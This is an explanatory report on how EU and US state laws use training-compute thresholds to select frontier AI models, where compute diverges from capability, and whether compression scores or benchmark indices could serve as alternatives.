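# Measuring general AI capability for regulation: compression, benchmark indices and other alternatives to fixed compute thresholds

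## How laws use training compute to select AI models

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, governments in the European Union and the United States have used it to decide which models' developers have extra duties, such as running safety tests, reporting incidents and publishing risk assessments. Lawmakers set a number of operations, called a compute threshold, and the rules apply to models whose training exceeded it.

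Lawmakers care about what a model can do and what harm might follow, but they count the operations used to train it because that count is easier to get. Training compute is thus a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters. Researchers have proposed other proxies that are more closely related to capability, including how well a model compresses text, a single score that combines many tests, and the length of task a model can finish. Whether any of these could replace compute in law, or only supplement it, depends on what the law uses the number for.

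### What the count measures

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called an architecture. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters to make the predictions slightly better. Then, in post-training, developers tune the model on examples of well-answered requests and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score from people or automatic checks.

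Training compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip, at 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Multiplying this figure by the number of chips and the number of weeks gives an upper limit on a training run's compute, since real chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

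A developer can also work out the figure in advance, from the size of the model and the amount of text. For language models the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four more. The estimate ignores some smaller computations, and for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

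Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly what 33,000 A100 chips could do in a week at full speed. This is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The same model would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

There is less agreement about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, and because many companies may fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a full count would never be finished. They also estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, excluding one small robotics model. Adding 14% to the example above gives 7.2 × 10^24, which is still under the threshold. But these figures are from 2024, and Heim and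 Koessler also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Lawmakers in the EU and in the American states have chosen to count post-training too.

### The European rule

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can be used for many different tasks, and heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Heim and Koessler summarize the heavier duties as notifying the European Commission, evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure.

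Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in June 2024, sets out which general-purpose AI models are classed as having systemic risk. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which must be evaluated with suitable technical methods, including benchmarks and other indicators. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission may also designate a model that it finds equivalent. The compute threshold appears only in Article 51(2), under which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

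Under the EU AI Act, the legal test is capability, and training compute is evidence of it that a provider may try to rebut. Recital 111, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" according to the state of the art when the law entered into force, and says that benchmarks and indicators should supplement the threshold. Measuring capability directly would therefore be a way to apply the existing test in Article 51(1)(a), which has been in the Act from the start but sets no numerical threshold.

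Recital 111 describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This relative standard rises whenever a developer releases a more advanced model, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it. Read strictly, the definition covers only a handful of models at a time, and a model that led the field last year could fall outside it. The presumption would still cover that model and every later one trained with as much compute. A capability measure would need a rule for how close to the most advanced models a model must be to qualify, which neither Article 51 nor the recital provides.

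### The American thresholds

The first working compute threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on October 30, 2023. Companies had to notify the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, report how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order when he took office, but three states have since written the 10^26 threshold into their own statutes.

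California came first. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The legislature then passed a lighter one, SB 53, which became law in September 2025. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

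Developers that meet the revenue condition have more duties. Suppose a start-up with revenues of $100 million trains a model above the compute threshold. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the start-up must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company with revenues of $600 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments in each transparency report, and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

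New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at first combined the threshold of 10^26 operations with a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, assuming a rather optimistic rental price for chips, that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million. At that price, a developer could exceed the compute threshold by about 40% before meeting the cost requirement, and the gap would widen as chips got cheaper. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the cost requirement with California's definitions, including the $500 million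 revenue condition, and set a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reported that the law is modeled on the California and New York bills. It uses the same two numbers and adds a yearly independent audit for large frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the threshold definitions in the three states "materially identical".

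| Law | Compute line | What counts towards it | Revenue condition | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 FLOP | Pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and similar steps before release | None | Law since August 2024 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
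| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Large developers file disclosures from January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

The compute threshold in California, New York and Illinois is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. In the EU, exceeding the threshold supports a presumption about a model's capability. In the three states, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so it determines which models qualify regardless of how capable they are. A better capability measure could be adopted under the existing wording of EU law, but the three states would need to change their definitions.

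### What a legal trigger has to do

A model that crosses one of these thresholds warrants closer scrutiny, but the law does not classify it as dangerous. Heim and Koessler call the threshold an "initial filter", meant to let regulators see what developers are building and to make companies work to understand the risks. They compare it with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks it creates. The user count identifies platforms where any harm would be widespread, whether or not harm has occurred.

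Heim and Koessler treat the choice of metric as one of five decisions. Lawmakers must also decide which risks to counter, which models could pose them, where to set the threshold, and what should happen when a model exceeds it. These decisions constrain each other. A crude metric is tolerable if exceeding the threshold only triggers a notification and some testing, but much less so if it determines which safeguards a company must install. Heim and Koessler want evidence about the particular model to decide on safeguards.

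A compute threshold set too low burdens developers of harmless models and overwhelms the regulator, while one set too high lets dangerous models escape scrutiny. When the duties are as light as California's, missing a dangerous model seems the worse error, because a developer covered by mistake only has to write some reports, whereas a missed model might go unexamined until something goes wrong. Wrongly covering a harmless model becomes a more serious error as the duties get heavier.

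The closer look usually relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. MMLU, a well-known example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The score depends on the model and on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and run-time budget that testers use to bring out what the model can do. A model that fails a problem when asked once, with no tools, may solve it with a calculator and ten attempts. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend that evaluators apply fine-tuning and other enhancements to reveal as much of the model's ability as possible. Unlike a FLOP count, which describes only a training run, a capability score describes a model together with a test procedure, and a law that used such a score would have to specify both.

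Heim and Koessler name six features that make training compute useful to regulators. One is that compute rises with the cost of development, so small companies mostly stay out of scope. A replacement would not need that feature, because a revenue condition like the one in the three state laws can protect small companies by itself. The other five are criteria for any replacement, and a sixth follows from a qualification in their argument.

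1. The measure tracks capability or risk. For compute, the connection runs through scaling laws, which are observed regularities between the compute that goes into a model and its loss, the size of its errors in prediction. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks, and more capable models can do more damage. Every link in that chain is a loose correlation, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".
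2. It is known early, before release and preferably before training. A company that knows its next model will be in scope can tighten security before there is anything to steal. The state laws rely on this when they cover a developer who has only begun a training run.
3. It is cheap. Developers already estimate their compute to plan their budgets, and the result is a single number.
4. Outsiders can verify it. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computing took place without seeing the training data or the design of the model.
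5. It is hard to manipulate. With a given method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the line ends up with a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. A developer who wants a low benchmark score may be able to get one and keep the capability.
6. It holds across architectures and training methods. Heim and Koessler tie compute to capability "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", and they accept that compute would become a worse metric if something other than today's deep learning took over. A measure that needs recalibrating for each new design would be least reliable for the models a regulator knows least about.

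California's legislature independently adopted some of these criteria. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. The department must prefer definitions that developers can apply early, that are simple, and that parties other than the developer can verify, which match the second, third and fourth criteria. The law also includes a looser version of the capability criterion, since its definition of a frontier model is supposed to keep pace with the actual frontier.

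The criteria conflict. Heim and Koessler grant that capability evaluations are a better proxy for risk than compute, but reject them as a first filter, at least for now, because they are harder to carry out and come too late. The cost of testing may fall, but the timing is harder to fix because testers need a trained model. A law that relied on test scores alone could not apply to a developer until the training run was over or at least well advanced.

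## Where training compute and capability come apart, and attempts to correct the count

Heim and Koessler link training compute to capability only for a given architecture and training method, and developers keep changing both. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. More pre-training meant a bigger model trained on more text, which usually made it more capable. Developers have since come to rely on other ways of raising capability, some of which add little to a FLOP count.

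### Better algorithms and data

A developer who finds a more efficient training method can reach the same result with fewer operations. Small improvements of this kind appear almost weekly, and some of them compound, according to Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter essay. The essay cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with roughly one-eighteenth of the parameters. The compute saving may be less than eighteenfold, because OpenAI never published GPT-4's size and a developer can train a small model on much more text, which takes more compute.

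More compute can also add little capability. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*. Some people in the industry suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

Finding those improvements also takes a lot of computation, which the legal counts leave out. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that final training runs made up a small share of such spending at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. Two models with the same FLOP count may therefore have taken very different amounts of experimentation to develop.

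### Reasoning training

Reasoning training is a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. It relies heavily on reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers software can check, such as those in mathematics and programming.

OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, is a prominent example of capability rising much more than training compute. Epoch AI compared o1 in its high-effort setting with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in MATH, which tests competition mathematics. Epoch AI thinks the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have barely changed the scores. Both the base model and the compute figure are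 Epoch AI's best guesses. The gains also reflect both the extra training and the much greater computation o1 uses for each answer.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved 10% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, when its reinforcement learning began, and 71% after 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, so including it in the FLOP count would raise the total by only about 20%.

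Reasoning training still used fairly little compute in 2025. A typical reasoning phase used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, while xAI's Grok 3 used more than 10^26 in total. But Epoch AI estimated that reasoning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* forecast that at roughly that pace, reasoning compute would catch up with the largest total training budgets, perhaps within a year, and then grow only as fast as they do, about fourfold a year.

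Cursor, which makes programming tools, reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on an existing model, and that post-training now used more compute than pre-training had. For a later version, Composer 2.5, Cursor attributes 85% of the compute to additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Moonshot's open model, Kimi K2.5. If the other 15% is Moonshot's share, Cursor used more than five times as much compute as Moonshot. These are Cursor's own figures for models specialised in coding, and some of the additional training may not be reinforcement learning.

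It is harder to tell how far the largest developers have gone. The research firm SemiAnalysis claims in *RL environments and RL for science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share the GPT-4o base, so 18 months of progress in OpenAI's flagship models came from post-training alone. Experiments on small models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also suggest that the best share of a fixed budget to devote to reinforcement learning grows with model size. It rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Frontier models are far larger, so this is only a hint about them.

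Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training would miss most of the computation behind Composer 2.5. The EU and the American states do count post-training, but they give every operation equal weight, regardless of how much it affects capability. The same problem arises within reinforcement learning. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (Wilhelm, 2026) separates the compute used to generate trial answers, score them and update the model. A larger model uses more compute per token, so it gets fewer trials or updates from the same amount of compute. Wilhelm therefore wants researchers to report how compute is divided among these tasks as well as the total.

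Ranking models by training compute can even put two from the same developer in the wrong order of capability. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5 used less compute because OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 by putting more post-training into a smaller model. Epoch AI did not expect the next generation to repeat this. Scaling up post-training takes time, experiments and good data, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something quickly.

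### Extra computation at run time

Toby Ord argues in *How well does RL scale* that much of the apparent gain from reasoning training comes from run-time compute, which is needed again for every question. He estimates that the first reasoning models cost only about 1.01 times as much to train as their base models. The training let them make productive use of much longer chains of written reasoning, about 30 times longer in his example, and the extra length raised scores far more than the training did by itself.

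At that cost, few people could afford to use the model at full strength, which might limit the danger, but perhaps not for long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that harder tasks need more computation per answer, but argues that the cost of any fixed level of capability falls fast.

Tools can also make a model more capable without adding any training compute. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 does significantly better with tools than without them, and that Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model a much stronger programmer by connecting it to other software.

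A developer could deliberately build a highly capable model that stays below a compute threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes four ways to do this, which he takes from work by Pistillo and Villalobos. Three reduce training compute, by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or expanding an existing one. The fourth uses more compute at run time. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training FLOP when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model makes many attempts or reasons for longer. He offers these numbers as an illustration and has not measured them.

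Adding run-time compute to the legal count would be difficult. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, thinks that Article 51's phrase about cumulative compute used for training would have to be read quite broadly to cover reasoning models. In practice, the developer also does not set the amount of run-time compute in advance, since one customer may ask for a single quick answer and another may let the same model work for days.

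### Distillation and other uncounted compute

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student gets more information from each example than it would from plain text, because it is trained on the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Meta used distillation to produce the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from the larger Behemoth.

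Epoch AI says that policies typically count only the compute used to train the student model itself, but it is not obvious how much of the teacher's compute to add. Epoch AI's list of large models gives a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Behemoth. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student on Behemoth's outputs. The student is at half the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP if only its own training counts, and at more than five times the threshold if all of Behemoth's compute is added. But adding all of it would put every student of Behemoth over the threshold, including a tiny model that runs on a phone and can do very little.

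The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, whereas Executive Order 14110 did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, which was trained partly on text written by GPT-4o, generating the synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI says no current rule counts the compute that goes into reward models, the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning, although their quality largely determines how well that training works.

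### Whether compute still works as a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker has argued that these problems undermine compute thresholds altogether. In Ansari's summary, she calls the thresholds shortsighted because they ignore improvements made at run time and assume a stable relationship between training compute and capability. She also thinks a model trained with more compute may pose less risk than one trained with less.

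Hyperdimensional objects that a compute threshold gives AI developers another reason to use less compute, which they already want to do because it is expensive. Some financial rules also apply only above a certain size, but banks generally want to grow. The essay also argues that if lawmakers raise the threshold to keep up with the largest models, smaller developers will soon reach the same capability below it, while if lawmakers leave it unchanged, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

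Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, like Heim and Koessler, would use it only to choose which models need testing. It argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the models with the most compute, and that without some filter every start-up would have to pay for expensive tests on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Transformer answers the objection that o1 broke the link between training compute and capability by suggesting that lawmakers could count reinforcement learning and even run-time compute, or could cover any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. Versions of California's vetoed SB 1047 did the latter, which Transformer admits is "a bit of a fudge" and which again requires a way to measure capability.

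Epoch AI criticises compute thresholds but reaches a similar view to Heim and Koessler, for much the same practical reasons. Ansari cites two further defences of thresholds. Pistillo and colleagues support them if regulators add capability tests and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues propose a way to define and update the EU's compute count, but their proposal covers only training.

This defence only requires the most capable models to be above the threshold, even if compute doesn't rank them correctly. Whether they are depends on where the threshold is set. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding 10% for o1's reasoning training gives about 4.2 × 10^25, so on these rough estimates o1 would have been above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the American threshold of 10^26.

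### Adjusting the count for better methods

One possible correction is to express training in effective compute, which multiplies the raw count by the improvement in methods since a base year:

effective compute = C × g^t

Here C is training compute in FLOP, g is the factor by which methods become more efficient each year, and t is the number of years since the base year. Suppose a result took 10^25 FLOP in the base year. Two years later, a developer needs 10^25 ÷ g² FLOP to match it, which is about 1.1 × 10^24 if g is 3 and about 2.8 × 10^23 if g is 6. A legal threshold in effective compute would work like a threshold in raw compute that falls by a factor of g every year.

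One estimate of g is about 3, another is about 6 with a range from 1 to 50, and a third is between 16 and 60. The table shows the same example under each estimate.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | FLOP needed two years later to match a 10^25 result |
|---|---|
| 1 (no improvement) | 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 16 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 50 | 4.0 × 10^21 |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

Researchers disagree partly about what to measure. They have to define "the same result," which could mean equal loss on a text or an equal score on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (2025) joins many benchmarks into one scale, which allows comparisons over longer periods. Their estimates also depend on whether they count post-training and distillation as better methods, and on whether they follow the leading developers or the ones catching up. Uncertain data add to the disagreement.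 Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tried this on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Legislators would have to write a single value of g into a statute, even though scientists can report a range, and that value would determine who is covered. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP two years after the base year has an effective compute of 9 × 10^24 FLOP if g is 3, just under the EU's threshold, and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP if g is 6, well over it. A developer whose model was covered because of the chosen value would have good grounds to challenge it.

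Even with an agreed value of g, the threshold would soon cover a great many models. At g = 3, a threshold of 10^25 falls to about 1.2 × 10^23 after four years. At least 324 models were likely already above 10^23 by May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* (2025). Epoch AI also doubts that updating the number would be enough, because nobody yet understands how reasoning training, distillation and the other new methods add to capability or affect each other.

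### Thresholds relative to the largest training run

A threshold set in effective compute falls over time when measured in raw compute. Lawmakers could instead raise the raw threshold by tying it to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes how this might work. At the start of each quarter, the regulator identifies the model with the most training compute. For the next three months, extra duties apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Epoch AI's database also defines "frontier" models relatively, as those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out (*Data on AI Models*).

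A relative threshold would keep the regulator's workload fairly steady. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for 2025 to 2028 put 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run, though their 90% intervals range from 6 to 35. A relative threshold also resembles the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models.

But a single company can raise a relative threshold for every developer. In Epoch AI's list, the model that used the most training compute before 2025 is Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^24. xAI's release of Grok 3 in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. A new model with as much compute as GPT-4o or o1 would then no longer have qualified, although it would have been just as capable as it was a month earlier. Kumar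 and Manning say that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier. If a certain level of skill makes a model useful for building weapons, a relative threshold will eventually exclude models with that skill from regulation, and better training methods will make this happen sooner.

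### How many models cross the fixed line

Kumar and Manning also forecast what will happen if the fixed thresholds stay the same. They start from the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They get this rate by averaging a historical rate of 6.3 and another analyst's projection of 3.4, giving the projection three times the weight. They assume that 40% of the total goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it. They fill each size range with simulated models until its compute runs out, and repeat the process 1,000 times with different assumptions.

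| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP, median (90% interval) | Models above 10^26 FLOP, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020 through 2023, the true counts fell inside their intervals every time. This is an easy test because the method draws on data from the same years. The medians are probably too low, because the data come from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many lesser-known ones. The number of models the EU regulates could still be smaller than the medians, because some models never reach the European market and others may not count as general-purpose.

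In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data. Epoch AI also counts a base model and everything post-trained from it as one model, so the total would be higher if a law counted each major post-trained version separately.

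The number of models above the threshold is uncertain. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that it believes are below that line but cannot rule out. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the list omits more than a year of releases. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It inferred several of the others from benchmark scores, so outsiders were already using capability to estimate compute, whereas the law intends compute to indicate capability. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to cross the EU's line within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

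## How a language model's predictions become a compression score

Training compute predicts capability through its effect on a model's loss, so a regulator could instead measure the finished model's loss directly, regardless of the chips, data and algorithms used to train it. A model's loss on a text gives the size the text would be if it were compressed using the model. Claude Shannon worked out the theory behind this in 1948.

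### From probabilities to bits

Lossless compression turns a text into a shorter string of bits from which a receiver can recover the original exactly. It works by giving likely symbols short codes and unlikely symbols long ones. There are 2^k different strings of k bits, so a code that is k bits long uses up 1/2^k of the available codes. If each symbol gets a share of the codes equal to its probability p, then 1/2^k = p, and the length of its code is

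bits = −log₂ p

A symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit to encode, one with probability 1/4 takes two, and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. If the probabilities are right, no other code is shorter on average.

The ideal code length for a symbol is usually not a whole number of bits. A symbol with probability 0.45 should take 1.15 bits, but a code for a single symbol must be a whole number of bits long. Arithmetic coding solves this by encoding the whole message as one number between 0 and 1. The sender divides the range from 0 to 1 among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the actual first symbol's part, divides that part among the possible second symbols in the same way, and so on.

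*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the string AIXI and a toy model whose only symbols are A, I and X. The model gives A a probability of 0.45 as the first letter, so A gets the range from 0 to 0.45. After an A, it gives A, I and X probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The letter I therefore gets the part from 20% to 80% of the way along A's range, which is 0.09 to 0.36.

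| Letter | Probability, given the letters before it | Range after this letter | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0 to 0.45 | 1.15 |
| I | 0.60 | 0.09 to 0.36 | 0.74 |
| X | 0.35 | 0.2655 to 0.36 | 1.51 |
| I | 0.20 | 0.3222 to 0.3411 | 2.32 |

The width of the last range is 0.0189, the product of the four probabilities, and −log₂ 0.0189 is 5.73 bits. The sender needs a string of bits that identifies a smaller range inside this one. Starting with the range from 0 to 1, each bit halves what remains, and the string 0101010 narrows it to between 0.3281 and 0.3359, which is inside the last range. The message therefore takes 7 bits, compared with 32 in an ordinary text file. The receiver runs the same model, sees that the number is below 0.45, writes down an A, and decodes the rest in the same way.

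The last I accounts for 40% of the ideal total of 5.73 bits, because the model gave it a probability of only 0.2. If the model had given it a probability of 0.8, the total would have been 3.73 bits. A model that had no information about the text and gave each letter a probability of one third would have needed 6.34 bits.

The gap between 5.73 and 7 bits looks large only because the message is short. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) puts the overhead at less than two bits for a message of any length. Researchers therefore rarely produce the compressed file, and instead report the sum of −log₂ p over the text.

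Working compressors of this kind do exist, though. The University of Washington's *Meet LLMc* (2025) describes one that uses a simpler method than arithmetic coding. It stores the true next token's rank in the model's list of guesses, which is usually a small number because the true token tends to be near the top. As with arithmetic coding, the receiver must run the same model on the same preceding text to reverse the process.

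### From loss per token to bits per character

The cross-entropy loss that developers minimise in pre-training is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Apart from the unit, this is the average code length per token. Developers use natural logarithms, which give a result in nats, and one nat is 1 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. The whole text therefore compresses to

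total bits = (loss in nats per token × tokens) ÷ ln 2

Dividing by the number of characters gives bits per character, or BPC:

BPC = (loss in nats per token × tokens) ÷ (characters × ln 2)

The last step matters because developers divide text into tokens in different ways. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* reports that subword tokens, the usual kind, typically carry about four times as much text as single bytes. The figure varies with the tokenizer, the program that divides the text. Longer tokens contain more text and are harder to guess, so they raise the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well.

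Suppose model A has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and its tokens average 4 characters, while model B has a loss of 2.3 nats per token and its tokens average 5 characters. Model A's BPC is 2.0 ÷ (4 × 0.693) = 0.72, and model B's is 2.3 ÷ (5 × 0.693) = 0.66. On a text of a million characters, model A makes 250,000 predictions and needs about 90 kilobytes, while model B makes 200,000 and needs about 83. Model B compresses better despite its higher loss per token, so a law that set a limit in loss per token would rank the two models in the wrong order.

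BPC corrects for differences in token size, but the tokenizer still affects how well a model predicts. Delétang and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia text with several tokenizers. For a model with 200,000 parameters, switching from single characters to a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens reduced the compressed size from 22.9% of the original to 19.3%. For a model with 38 million parameters, the same switch increased it from 6.4% to 9.0%. A score should reflect these changes because they are real differences in prediction.

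Some researchers report bits per byte instead of bits per character. The two are nearly the same for plain English, where a character takes up one byte, but they differ for many other scripts, whose characters take two or more. Compressed size as a percentage of the original size is equivalent to bits per byte. A byte is eight bits, so 8.3% of the original size is 0.66 bits per byte.

### Text models that compress images and speech

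Delétang and colleagues also tested whether language models can compress data other than text. They used one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs, and audiobook recordings. They cut everything into pieces of 2,048 bytes, turned the bytes of the images and recordings into text characters, and fed the pieces to Meta's Llama 2 and DeepMind's Chinchilla. They also trained small models on Wikipedia alone. For comparison, they ran two general-purpose compressors, gzip and LZMA2, as well as PNG for images and FLAC for sound.

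| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% |
| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| FLAC | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% | 89.5% |
| Small model trained on Wikipedia (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 1,408.9% |
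| Chinchilla (70 billion) | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

Each figure is the compressed size as a share of the original, so lower is better. Chinchilla beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech, although its training data was internet text and books. (The paper's abstract reports 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, lower than in the results table.) On random data, which nothing can compress, Chinchilla scored 100.8%.

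Chinchilla's parameters did not change during the test, so it must have picked up the patterns of each image or recording from the earlier part of the same piece. Delétang and colleagues call this in-context learning. The small model, which was trained on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia text better than gzip and LZMA2 did, but it more than doubled the size of the images and recordings. A narrow model can score well on one kind of text, so a regulator interested in general capability would have to test on several kinds of data.

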